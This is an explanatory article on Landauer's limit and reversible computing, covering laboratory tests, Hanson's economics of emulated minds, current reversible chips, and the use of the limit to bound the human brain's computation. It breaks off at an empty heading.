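# Landauer's Limit and Reversible Computing in Forecasts of AI and Brain-Emulation Hardware

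## Why erasing information costs energy, and how a computer can avoid it

Under Landauer's principle, a computer that erases one bit, leaving no trace of whether it was 0 or 1, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into its surroundings, where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the absolute temperature, and ln 2 is about 0.69. The product kT is the scale of random thermal energy, about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The minimum heat per erased bit, called Landauer's limit, is therefore about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Reversible computing uses steps that a machine could also run backwards. It erases few bits or none, so Landauer's limit sets little or no minimum on its energy use.

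Hardware forecasters care about Landauer's limit and reversible computing because both apply to any possible machine, including ones nobody yet knows how to build. The economist Robin Hanson relied on reversible computing in describing an economy of emulated human minds. The researcher Joe Carlsmith used Landauer's limit to bound how much computation the human brain performs. Others have used it to estimate how much computation chips, energy supplies and even a colder universe could support. All of them rely on work by two IBM physicists, Rolf Landauer and Charles Bennett, between 1961 and 1989.

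### Landauer's argument

Landauer (1961), in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process*, began with a particle that can rest in either of two wells separated by a hill, with the left well standing for 0 and the right for 1. The operation "restore to one" must leave the particle on the right wherever it started. Someone who knows where the particle is can leave it alone if it is already on the right, or push it over the hill from the left and brake it on the way down, recovering all the energy spent. A computer normally does neither, because it applies the same push whatever the data.

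Without friction, no fixed push can bring a particle to the same end state from both starting positions. Landauer showed this by imagining the process run backwards in time. Frictionless mechanics works equally well in reverse, so a particle starting at rest on the right, under one definite force, would have to end sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. But deterministic laws give only one outcome for each starting point. With friction, one push can easily work for both positions, because the surroundings absorb the difference.

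The general argument relies on counting states. Under physical laws, each complete microscopic state evolves into exactly one later state, and no two states evolve into the same one. Suppose the bit may hold either value, and the computer and its surroundings together may be in any of W states. After the reset, the bit has only one possible value, but there must still be W possible states overall, so the surroundings must have at least twice as many possible states as before. Entropy is k times the natural logarithm of the number of states, so the entropy of the surroundings rises by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this means the surroundings absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. Landauer cautioned that this reasoning does not guarantee that a real device can reach the minimum.

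When a computer erases information, it usually exports entropy as heat. *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (Bennett, 2011) points out that it can also export entropy by scrambling the arrangement of something in its environment. Strictly speaking, erasure uses up room for entropy to increase, which physicists call negentropy.

Ordinary logic gates erase information too. An AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. If the four possible inputs are equally likely, the output is 1 a quarter of the time, and no information is lost because both inputs must have been 1. The rest of the time the output is 0, which three different inputs could have produced, so log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of information about the input is lost. The average loss is three quarters of that, about 1.19 bits. Multiplying by kT ln 2 gives the minimum heat released,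 0.82 kT, or 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Landauer analyzed the same gate inside a three-bit machine and printed the minimum as 1.18 kT, but that number is the loss in bits and still has to be multiplied by ln 2.

Whether the heat is wasted depends on whether the erased bit is random or computed. Bennett compares erasing a random bit to slowly compressing a gas. The entropy of the memory falls by as much as the entropy of the surroundings rises, so the total need not change. A computed bit is determined by the input, so it has no entropy of its own, and erasing it permanently raises the total. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (Frank, 2019) describes the same loss in terms of correlations. A computed bit is correlated with other bits in the machine, and once its information has dispersed into the thermal motion of the environment, nobody can recover the correlation.

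### Maxwell's demon

The random case resolves a puzzle posed by James Clerk Maxwell. He imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, at a door between two chambers of gas, letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. The resulting temperature difference could drive an engine, seemingly violating the second law of thermodynamics. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box. The demon inserts a partition, notes which half holds the molecule, and lets it push the partition outwards, which yields kT ln 2 of work.

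Early writers supposed that the demon's measurement must dissipate energy. Bennett argued that measurement can in principle avoid this, but that the demon's memory then holds a random bit, and clearing it for the next round dissipates at least the kT ln 2 that the demon gained. The philosophers John Earman and John Norton objected that Landauer's principle cannot independently defend the second law if it is derived from that law. Bennett considers this the strongest objection and accepts that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) still disputes his account. The circularity matters little for a forecast of computer hardware, which can take the second law for granted.

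### Computing without erasing

Landauer knew that a gate could keep enough of its input to be reversible. Bennett and Landauer's *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985), an article in Scientific American, describes one example, the Fredkin gate. It has three input lines and three output lines. If the first line, called the control line, carries 0, the other two bits pass through unchanged, and if it carries 1, they swap. When the control line carries *a*, the second line carries *b* and the third carries a fixed 0, the third output is *a* AND *b*. The other two outputs hold just enough extra information to recover *a* and *b*.

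Landauer thought these leftover bits would make a reversible machine useless. They pile up with every operation, and erasing them at the end would seem to take as much energy as the gates had saved.

*Logical Reversibility of Computation* (Bennett 1973) showed how a computer can avoid erasing information. The machine runs its program and records enough at each step to identify the step before. It then copies the answer onto a blank tape, which is reversible because the machine can subtract the copy again. Finally, it runs the whole program backwards, which computer scientists call uncomputing. This uses up the history, leaving the history tape blank, the original input on the working tape, and the answer on its own tape. The machine can clear the history without erasing information because the history isn't random but follows from the computation.

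Making a computation reversible in this way takes about twice as many steps, and enough memory to hold one record for every step. Memory is the harder constraint. Bennett's first remedy was to cut a job of v steps and s units of memory into n segments and uncompute each one before starting the next. The machine then needs room for v/n records for the current segment and n saved restart points of size s. The total is smallest, at 2√(vs), when n is √(v/s). A job of a trillion steps that uses a million units of memory would then need two billion units instead of a trillion.

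In 1989 Bennett applied the trick repeatedly. To advance by two segments, the machine computes the first, computes the second from it, and then uncomputes the first. That takes three runs and leaves only one new restart point. The machine can then treat the pair as a single longer segment and repeat the process. After ten rounds, 1,024 segments take 3¹⁰, or 59,049, runs, about 58 times as many as running each segment once, but the machine never holds more than 11 restart points at once.

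Larger groups save time and use more memory. In general, a reversible machine can do a job that takes an ordinary machine time T and memory S in time proportional to T^(1+ε)/S^ε, with memory proportional to S(1 + log(T/S)). Here ε can be any positive number, however small, but memory is also multiplied by about ε·2^(1/ε), which is already around 100 when ε is 0.1. Klaus-Jörn Lange, Pierre McKenzie and Alain Tapp later showed that memory needs to grow only by a constant factor if the machine can take exponentially long.

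Landauer's limit is the minimum energy lost for each bit erased. Conventional chips erase bits as they compute, so they can't improve beyond this limit. A reversible machine erases nothing as it computes, so the limit doesn't apply. It still loses energy to things like friction and electrical resistance, but these losses have no fixed minimum. Bennett and Landauer give the example of balls moving through pipes full of a viscous fluid. The drag is proportional to the speed, so running at half the speed halves the energy lost per operation. Adiabatic circuits apply the same idea to electronics by changing their voltages gradually.

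In principle, the computer does not even have to run slowly. Bennett (1982), in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, cites models by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which perfectly elastic billiard balls compute at finite speed without dissipating energy. But thermal motion within the balls would cause errors after a few dozen collisions, and correcting those errors discards information and so gives off heat.

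Reversible computing still requires some erasure at the start or end of a computation. Wolpert, Korbel and colleagues (2024), in *Is stochastic thermodynamics the key to understanding the energy costs of computation?*, note that a single reversible run may dissipate no energy, but the full cycle, in which a new input overwrites the old one, must dissipate some. In Bennett's scheme, that amount grows with the size of the inputs and answers. A long calculation on a small input could therefore still avoid nearly all the energy loss from erasure.

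### Laboratory tests

Nobody tested the principle for fifty years because 10⁻²¹ joules is too little heat to measure directly. A method from the physicist Ken Sekimoto solved this problem by calculating the heat from a particle's path and the forces acting on it.

A group in Lyon used it for the first test in 2012, which *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes more fully. Their memory was a glass bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser jumping between two spots 10,000 times a second made two wells for the bead. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser until the barrier between the wells fell from more than 8 kT to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the cell so that the drag of the water carried the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. As the cycles grew longer,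 the average heat fell and levelled off at Landauer's limit. The test was imperfect because the bead ended in the correct well at most about 95 percent of the time, and the group measured only the heat from the drag force. They estimated from simulations that the remaining heat was about a tenth of the limit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. They tracked a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide with a camera and adjusted electric forces on it every ten milliseconds, so that it moved as if it sat in a double well whose shape they chose. The work per erasure, extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT, against a prediction of 0.69 kT. In a control, they lowered and raised the barrier in the same way but never tilted the wells, so the particle ended on either side at random.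 This took 0.05 ± 0.03 kT of work, close to the predicted zero. The control may be the more important result, because it shows that a very similar manipulation takes almost no work when it merges no states.

In 2016, Jeongmin Hong and colleagues tested single-bit operations on another kind of memory, nanomagnets, and their results also agreed with the limit. There is less evidence on reversible operations. *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* (2024), a review, cites an experiment in which a logically reversible operation on a bit with an energy of 30 kT dissipated only 0.01 kT, far below the limit, while irreversible operations dissipated much more than kT ln 2. The exact figure of kT ln 2 assumes that the states for 0 and 1 are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reports an experiment with unequal wells in which erasure took less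 work than kT ln 2.

Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025), in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*, tested a device that, unlike these, resembles a commercial memory chip. It was a DRAM cell, the basic unit of most computers' working memory, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The group counted that charge electron by electron at about 300 kelvin. Erasing a bit released more heat than Landauer's limit at every setting, even with effectively unlimited time, and the efficiency fell as they made the erasure more reliable.

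The explanation is that a capacitor's energy has only one valley, while the bead could rest in either of two. Changing the voltage only shifts that valley, so a stored bit starts out of equilibrium, and erasure begins with charge running downhill and releasing heat. Erasing the bit more slowly does not help. Shimizu and colleagues expect the same constraint across much of modern electronics, which is mostly transistors and capacitors.

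### Norton's objection

Norton later argued in *A Hot Mess* (Inference, 2019) that Landauer's principle has no sound proof. Norton says the usual derivations misuse Boltzmann's formula, which applies when a system wanders among its possible states. A memory holding data has to stay in one definite state to be useful. Calling the bit "half likely to be 0" describes what someone knows about it, or how often each value turns up, and gives it no extra thermodynamic entropy. On this view, erasure moves the system from one state to another without compressing anything. Entropy does appear in the textbook procedure, but only because the procedure begins by dropping the barrier between the bit's two states and letting it wander.

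Jordan and Manikandan (2019), in *Some Like It Hot*, reply that moving the system to the right place requires knowing where it is. Whoever or whatever applies the correct push then holds a record of the bit, so the information has only moved. Their method for erasing a memory with N states is to lower the barriers, push the particle slowly to one end, raise the barriers, and slowly remove the push. It works the same way whatever the memory held, and it takes kT ln N of energy. Norton answers that present computers happen to work this way, but that nobody has proved every possible eraser must.

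Jordan and Manikandan have the stronger case. The counting argument requires only that one fixed procedure erase the bit whichever value it holds, so it applies even if the bit never switches values on its own. An eraser that reads the bit first, then chooses a procedure to match, must still clear its record of what it read.

Norton's other argument matters more for forecasts, because it would apply to reversible computers as well. A thermodynamically reversible process needs forces in near-perfect balance, but at the scale of molecules, thermal jostling is then as likely to carry the process backwards as forwards. To make a step likely to have finished, the designer must give the final state a higher total entropy. Odds of 20 to 1 require an entropy increase of k ln 20, or about 3k, more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. Norton holds that every step requires such an increase, whatever logical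 operation it performs.

Jordan and Manikandan respond that outside work can drive the system through its stages, so it need not wait for a lucky fluctuation. Norton replies that the driving apparatus fluctuates too. A piston light enough to balance the pressure of one molecule would itself jump around like a molecule. The experiments do not settle this, since Sekimoto's method deliberately leaves out the energy used by the camera, the computer and the rest of the equipment.

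But a computer needs certainty only at the end of a computation, not at every step. Bennett and Landauer describe machines that drift through a computation as an enzyme drifts along a strand of DNA, stepping backward nearly as often as forward. For each net step forward, such a machine dissipates kT times the natural logarithm of the ratio of forward to backward steps. With eleven forward steps for every ten backward, that is about 0.1 kT, well under Landauer's limit, though the machine takes 21 steps to advance by one. Norton is right that it takes energy to drive a computation forward and make it reliable, but this doesn't mean that every logical step must dissipate a fixed amount of several kT.

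### The cost of finishing on time

Faster erasure takes more work. In the feedback trap, the work per erasure was 0.71 kT plus an excess inversely proportional to the length of the cycle. On Jun and colleagues' fit, a cycle of about 15 seconds, roughly the time the particle took to diffuse from one well to the other, required 2.1 kT, while a cycle ten times longer required 0.85 kT.

This pattern is a theorem in stochastic thermodynamics, the physics of small systems far from equilibrium. Wolpert and colleagues state it for systems that jump between discrete states while in contact with a source of heat. The entropy such a process creates beyond Landauer's limit, in units of k, is at least the square of the total change in the states' probabilities, divided by twice the average number of jumps. Erasing a random bit changes the probabilities from one half each to one and zero, a total change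 of 1. If the bit jumps ten times on average, erasing it dissipates at least 0.05 kT more than Landauer's limit. A faster process leaves time for fewer jumps, which raises this minimum.

Other constraints increase the energy a computer wastes. A process tuned to waste nothing on one mix of inputs will waste energy on any other mix it handles differently. A clocked chip repeats the same physical process at every tick while the statistics of its data keep changing, so it cannot be tuned to all of them. Wolpert and colleagues conclude that Landauer's limit is "almost useless for analyzing real-world computers", because nearly all the heat from actual machines comes from these additional losses.

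These energy losses occur even when nothing is erased, so a reversible computer in contact with its surroundings has them too. Its advantage is that its losses shrink as it runs more slowly and can fall below kT ln 2.

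## Hanson's economics of emulated minds on reversible hardware

Running a reversible computer more slowly saves energy but gets less computation out of each machine. Robin Hanson worked out which speed is cheapest and used the answer to describe a society of "ems", his word for working computer emulations of particular human brains.

### Why slower circuits lose less

A chip stores a bit as a voltage on a small capacitance, C. In CMOS, the transistor technology used in nearly all current chips, a gate abruptly connects that capacitance to a supply at voltage V. This turns ½CV² of energy into heat, however low the resistance of the path. When the bit changes back, the gate discharges the capacitance to ground, and another ½CV² becomes heat.

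An adiabatic circuit raises its supply voltage gradually to V. The voltage on the capacitance, C, stays close to the supply voltage, so the voltage across the resistance, R, that the charge flows through stays small. If the rise takes a time t, much longer than RC, the energy lost is (RC/t)CV². The supply then ramps down and recovers the charge. Doubling t halves both the energy lost per operation and the number of operations per second, so the power dissipated falls to a quarter.

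Real circuits fall short of this. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, adds two terms to the formula. One is a loss that is the same at any speed, which occurs, for instance, when a transistor switches off before all the charge has returned. The other is leakage, a current that constantly flows through the transistors, so the energy it wastes per operation grows with t. Each operation therefore uses the least energy at the speed where the leakage loss equals the charging loss, and uses more at slower speeds.

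Adiabatic circuits also need reversible logic to achieve their full energy savings. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, the charge has no path back to the supply, and the circuit loses energy on the scale of CV². Thornton puts the switching energy of present CMOS at about a million times Landauer's limit, so avoiding erasure can save energy long before chips approach that limit.

### The cheapest speed

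Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, considered a processor that costs p to rent for a unit of time and runs at speed s. Its power grows with s², so energy and cooling cost qs², where q reflects both their price and how much energy the circuit loses. The processor does s operations in that time, so each operation costs

p/s + qs.

Running faster spreads the hardware rent over more operations but uses more energy per operation. The total cost per operation is lowest at speed s = √(p/q), where the two terms each equal √(pq) and the total is 2√(pq). At that speed, the owner spends as much on energy and cooling as on hardware, whatever the prices.

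Suppose q is 1 and p is 4. The best speed is 2, and each operation costs 2 for hardware and 2 for energy. If p falls to 1, the best speed falls to 1, and each operation costs 1 for hardware and 1 for energy. Cutting the price of hardware to a quarter has only halved the cost of computation. The same budget now rents four times as many processors, each running at half the speed.

Hanson's proof leaves out the residue and the leakage. Suppose a fixed loss adds 1 to the cost of every operation. If p and q are both 1, the owner spends 1 on hardware and 2 on energy. If p falls to 0.01, hardware costs 0.1 and energy 1.1, so energy takes more than 90 percent of the budget and further cuts in hardware prices save little. The equal split also fails if hardware is so expensive that √(p/q) is above the circuit's top speed. The owner then runs the circuit at top speed and spends more on hardware than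 on energy.

### Em cities

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumed that brain emulations ("ems") become cheap and that anyone with spare hardware can copy a willing em. Competition among the copies then pushes almost all wages to within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em, so the price of computation largely determines how ems live.

Hanson expected ems to spend about as much on renting their hardware as on the energy and cooling to run it. He also expected an em's cost to be proportional to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. In his formula, faster circuits lose more energy per operation, but brains are highly parallel, so a fast em can use more processors, each running at the cheapest speed, instead of faster ones. An em can also change speed temporarily on the same hardware. By Hanson's formula, running at twice or half the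 cheapest speed raises the cost per operation by only 25 percent.

All this hardware gives off heat. Hanson thinks the best way to cool it on a large scale is to push cool fluid past it, and that the main expense is the pipes and the space they fill. In the book's *Introduction*, racks of computers fill about half the volume of an em city, and pipes for cooling and transport fill the other half. The pipes draw in iced water, and hot air rises into clouds above.

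Hanson argues that cooling need not limit the size of such a city. Heat grows with the city's volume, and the surface that fluids can cross grows more slowly, but he says branching pipes can reach every part of the city at a modest cost. Each time the city doubles in volume, pipes take up the same additional fraction of it. Economists often model the value a city produces as growing faster than its size, which would more than pay for the extra pipes. The argument depends on a large supply of cool air or water nearby.

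The claim about volume is weaker than the claim about spending. Half the budget pays for both power generation and cooling, and the power stations could be outside the city. A dollar's worth of pipe may also take up a different amount of space than a dollar's worth of processors. If the pipes' share rises with every doubling, it can be half only for cities of a certain size.

The book also describes how two ems that have exchanged messages later reverse the exchange within an agreed "reversing period". The idea comes from a paper Hanson wrote 24 years earlier.

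### What a reversible agent still has to erase

Bennett's construction applies to a computation that takes an input, returns an answer and stops. In *Reversible Agents*, Hanson (1992) asked what happens when the computer is a robot that pursues goals, observes a changing world, communicates with others and never stops.

Some goals require lowering the entropy of part of the world. If a bridge has less entropy than the materials it is made of, a robot building it must use free energy to make up the difference. The robot can recover the free energy it used on the scaffolding by taking the scaffolding down, but it can't recover what it used on the bridge this way without undoing the goal.

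To explain the energy needed for observation, Hanson imagines a robot searching a maze for food. If the walls stay still, the robot can record every wall it touches, eat, and then retrace its steps, undoing each measurement. It ends up knowing that it has eaten but not where. If a wall has moved, the robot can no longer undo its record of where the wall used to be. In general, an agent has to use energy to erase anything it remembers about the past that it can't infer from the present.

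The agent can reduce this energy loss by quickly condensing its observations into facts that are likely to stay true. When the robot reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out and leave only a "dead end" tag at the entrance. The walls inside can then move without causing any energy loss, provided the path remains a dead end.

An agent with limited memory can't keep its whole history. Hanson adapts Bennett's repeated uncomputing so that some processors compute forwards while others reverse earlier work. In a version with five levels and a branching factor of four, ten processors do the work of one ordinary processor at about the same speed. The agent erases one block of memory every 4⁵, or 1,024, cycles.

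A message can use less energy if the sender still remembers it, because the sender can then take it back, which lets the receiver clear it without erasing anything. Both sides can store their messages and reverse them later, as long as they start and finish their long cycles at about the same time. If the sender has forgotten the message, the receiver has to use energy to erase it.

Hanson suspects that observation dissipates the most energy, and his model helps explain why. Suppose each block of memory holds a billion bits and compresses to half that size before erasure. The agent then erases about 490,000 bits per cycle on average. If a tenth of what it observes goes out of date before it can reverse the observation, observing more than about 5 million bits per cycle dissipates more energy than this erasure. The agent can reduce its other losses by running more slowly, which cuts friction,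 or by waiting longer between erasures, but both give the world more time to change. Hanson warns against taking such a crude model too precisely.

These energy requirements make little difference to the energy budget in *The Age of Em*. An agent that stores its observations can still reverse the calculations based on them, so it eventually has to erase only the observations. At Landauer's limit and room temperature, erasing a billion bits per second takes about 3 × 10⁻¹² watts. A circuit that dissipates a million times as much energy per bit would still need only 3 microwatts. Most ems also work in virtual reality, which is a computation and could in principle be reversed too.

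The extra hardware matters more, because if ten processors do the work of one and all ten lose energy, both terms in Hanson's cost formula rise tenfold. The owner still splits the budget equally but pays ten times as much for each useful operation. A reversible design made for brain emulation might need less duplication. But the book also says ems on reversible hardware use much less energy than human brains at the same speed, which would require the savings from slow operation to outweigh this overhead.

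### Hanson's dates

In 1992, Hanson expected the energy lost per logic operation to fall below the equivalent of one erased bit by 2015. He relied on a 1988 projection by Robert Keyes of IBM and noted that the loss had fallen tenfold every five years for decades. In 2013, he expected this to happen around 2035, 20 years later than he had first forecast.

Even 2035 now looks too early. If present CMOS is six orders of magnitude above the limit, closing the gap at the old rate of improvement would take another 30 years, and that rate probably can't continue that long. Frank (2020), in slides for a workshop on reversible computing, explains that thermal noise makes the smallest transistors leak when the energy on their gates falls below about 1 to 2 electronvolts. Practical circuits need more energy per bit because they use wider transistors, drive several gates with each signal, and charge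 the wires in between. In the industry's 2015 roadmap, these overheads multiplied the energy per bit by 375 to 600. Frank concludes that ordinary logic will level off near 1,000 electronvolts per bit, which is more than 50,000 times Landauer's limit at room temperature.

Individual laboratory devices come much closer to Landauer's limit. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, reports a superconducting memory bit that switches at −269°C using an estimated five times the minimum energy for that temperature. That minimum is about 75 times lower than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would use enough energy to cancel the saving.

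Hanson expected chips to reach Landauer's limit first and then switch to reversible designs. On Frank's figures, conventional chips never reach it. But Thornton's point about CV² means they don't have to, because reversible logic is worth using as soon as it saves more switching energy than its extra circuitry uses.

### Reversible chips so far

Engineers have known how to build reversible circuits for decades. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli designed reversible gates around 1980, and Michael Frank worked on test systems at MIT in the 1990s. In 2013, Hänninen, Lu and colleagues simulated a multiplier that used Bennett's scheme (*Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*). Frank blamed the slow progress on a lack of money and researchers, according to *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rodolfo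 Rosini adds, in Works in Progress' *Computers of the future*, that quantum computing drew funding away and that conventional chips were improving too fast for a rival to catch up.

Rosini runs Vaire Computing, a London company founded in 2021, where Frank now works. Its first test chip, Ice River, combines reversible logic with a resonator, a circuit that sends energy back and forth. An outside company made the chip in an ordinary 22-nanometre CMOS process. According to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, the chip used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation when Vaire tested it in August 2025.

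Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, summarising a report in EE Times, reports that Vaire compared the power lost by its resonator with that lost by a standard driver that switches the voltage abruptly. With data moving at 500 megahertz, the standard driver lost 1.77 times as much power on an array of capacitors and 1.41 times as much on an adder. The resonator therefore saved 44 percent on the capacitors and 29 percent on the adder, so the figure in Science News is evidently for the adder.

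Simulations had predicted a ratio of 2, or a 50 percent saving. Clarke described that saving in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* while Vaire was still waiting for the chip. In May, Kahn (2025) reported the same percentage in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* as the result of "initial tests".

Ice River shows that a chip can recover energy while computing, but not that a reversible adder beats the best conventional one. Hannah Earley, Vaire's chief technology officer, told Clarke that the team had kept the logic simple and unoptimised, and that a second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. Rosini concedes that the added complexity of reversible logic offsets some of the savings. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept.

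Newer designs may save more energy. In *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026) simulated small adiabatic circuits in a more advanced process. Their gates used as little as about a fifth of the energy of conventional ones, with the largest savings at lower frequencies and higher voltages. But running the circuits more slowly does not remove all the losses. Each gate partly charges an output that should stay at zero and then discards that charge, and it can't recover the last of the charge on the other output. Transistors with a lower switching threshold reduce both losses but leak more, so they save energy only above about 100 megahertz.

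*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a design that recycles about 29/30 of its energy each clock cycle, so it loses roughly a thirtieth of what comparable CMOS would. This roughly thirtyfold reduction would be a large practical gain, but it is far smaller than the factor of a million between present CMOS and Landauer's limit.

### If AI comes before ems

Hanson guessed that ems would arrive within about a century and be the first machines able to replace human workers wholesale. He expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human-level ability by then. That order now looks wrong, since AI systems already do a good deal of skilled office work and nobody has emulated a human brain. Hanson never claimed much certainty. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) quotes him as expecting his analysis to usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his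 key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent allowing for the chance that they don't.

Hanson's cost formula applies beyond brain emulation to any work that many slow processors can share, including much of AI. Earley told FirstPrinciples that at half the clock speed, each chip draws a quarter of the power, so twice as many chips do the same work with half the power. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that cooler chips can sit closer together, which saves time and materials in moving data between them. In Hanson's formula, slowing the chips further stops reducing the total cost once hardware costs as much as energy and cooling.

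The argument about wages could also carry over, because it depends on workers being cheap to copy. But Hanson's predictions about em personalities, careers and retirement depend on ems being human minds.

Some software would benefit less. Adding slow processors doesn't speed up a calculation in which each step has to wait for the one before. Circuits that often sit idle are also poorly suited to reversible logic. A conventional gate uses switching energy only when its output changes, but an adiabatic gate charges and discharges on every cycle. If a signal changes only once in ten cycles, the adiabatic version starts with roughly a tenfold energy disadvantage. Thornton therefore expects reversible circuits to suit repetitive arithmetic that keeps the hardware busy, such as the calculations inside AI accelerators, with conventional logic handling control.

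## Using the limit to bound the computation of the human brain

Hanson's formula gives the cheapest speed for a processor, but not how many processors it takes to do the work of a brain. Joe Carlsmith studied that question in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) for Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that wanted to forecast when AI would match human abilities. He measured computation in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (such as multiplying two numbers) that a computer performs each second. One of his four methods used Landauer's limit to look for an upper bound on the brain's computation.

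### From watts to FLOP/s

The brain uses about 20 watts at a temperature of about 310 kelvin. Erasing a bit at that temperature releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Some estimates put the brain's power nearer 10 watts, and perhaps 40 percent of its energy goes to tasks other than signalling, but together these corrections would lower the ceiling by only about a factor of three. Cold air around the head doesn't raise the ceiling. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, explains that the relevant temperature is that of the blood and skull, because the brain's heat has to leave through them.

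A conventional computer that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps only an 8-bit result erases at least 8 bits. It could therefore do at most about 10²¹ such operations per second on the brain's energy budget. Actual multipliers also erase intermediate results. Hänninen and colleagues estimated that the most efficient current designs erase 8n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers. That is 512 bits when n is 8, which lowers the maximum to about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

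These figures apply to a computer built from conventional arithmetic circuits, and the brain may work differently. For example, a conventional computer needs a great many FLOPs to find the two prime factors of a large number. But the number determines its factors, so a machine can in principle replace the number with its factors without erasing any bits. If the brain worked like such a machine, matching it could take far more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s.

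Carlsmith therefore needed the further premise that matching the brain takes no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. This would follow if the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average and one FLOP is enough to reproduce that operation.

### Does the brain erase bits as it computes?

One reason to expect the brain to erase information at each step is that nearly all other computation does. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan* (2020), Kaplan, a physicist, expects roughly one erasure per operation in any computing system, because there are few complicated things to do with a bit before discarding it. Riedel adds that perception requires discarding information. Trillions of photons bounce off a flying rock towards the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right. This example shows that the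 brain discards most of its input, but not that it erases something at every step of processing that input.

Bennett's construction shows that a brain could, in principle, compute without erasing bits. Brains probably did not evolve such an elaborate method just to save kT ln 2 per bit while losing far more energy in other ways. But Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, told Carlsmith that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms early on, brains might have relied on them from the start.

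Wolpert doubts that reversible computing saves any energy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he argues that a machine must eventually erase everything it has stored before anyone can use it again. If so, the brain could not avoid erasure, and Carlsmith's premise would have stronger support. But in Bennett's scheme only the inputs and answers need erasing, and Riedel notes that for most interesting computations these are far smaller than the intermediate results. Carlsmith found the case for frequent erasure plausible but not decisive.

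### How much energy the brain's parts use

Carlsmith put more weight on the brain's hardware. Even if the brain's operations erase nothing, each one probably dissipates much more than 0.69 kT, the energy needed to erase one bit at Landauer's limit. A typical spike, the electrical pulse a cortical neuron sends, dissipates 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ kT. One molecule of ATP, the brain's main fuel, releases about 25 kT. The brain can use at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules per second, and Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten of them to do anything as useful as a FLOP. That implies a ceiling of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

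To dissipate less than 0.69 kT per operation, the brain would need machinery close to thermodynamically reversible, and it is poorly suited to this. Kaplan points out that the brain is large and warm, amplifies its signals to overcome noise, and relies on diffusion, which always increases entropy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank contrasts this with the designs he works on, in which signals travel by their own inertia. He can't rule out that some nearly reversible chemistry, such as the reactions that keep a cell in balance, contributes to thought, but he expects it to add little to the computation needed to simulate a brain.

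As Carlsmith noticed, this argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. It compares the energy of a FLOP-like operation directly with the brain's energy budget, so 0.69 kT has no special importance. The energy of one ATP molecule would work just as well and would give a lower ceiling.

### What the experts and Carlsmith concluded

All four physicists accepted the cap on erasures, at least as a rough estimate. Wolpert called it a legitimate back-of-the-envelope bound, but thought a rigorous version would take a large research project, because the brain constantly takes in new inputs and runs many computations at once, while the simple formula describes a single drop in entropy. Riedel thought it very reasonable to infer that 10²² FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, if a digital computer can simulate the brain's computation with modest overhead. Frank was reluctant to give any figure in FLOP/s,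 because so little is known about which processes in the brain matter for thinking.

Wolpert, Riedel and Kaplan also expected the true number to be much lower. Kaplan compared the method to using the world's population as an upper bound on fraudulent votes in an American election. He still thought it useful against people who say nobody has any idea how much the brain computes.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10 percent chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. The first figure comes mainly from counting the spikes that pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, and does not depend on Landauer's limit. Allowing between one and a hundred FLOPs for each of these spikes gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

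The limit constrains only the highest estimates of the brain's computation. One research group, for example, needed a large neural network to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of a single cortical neuron. Multiplying that network's computation by the number of neurons in the brain gives about 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is roughly where the limit begins to constrain estimates.

### How close is the brain to the limit?

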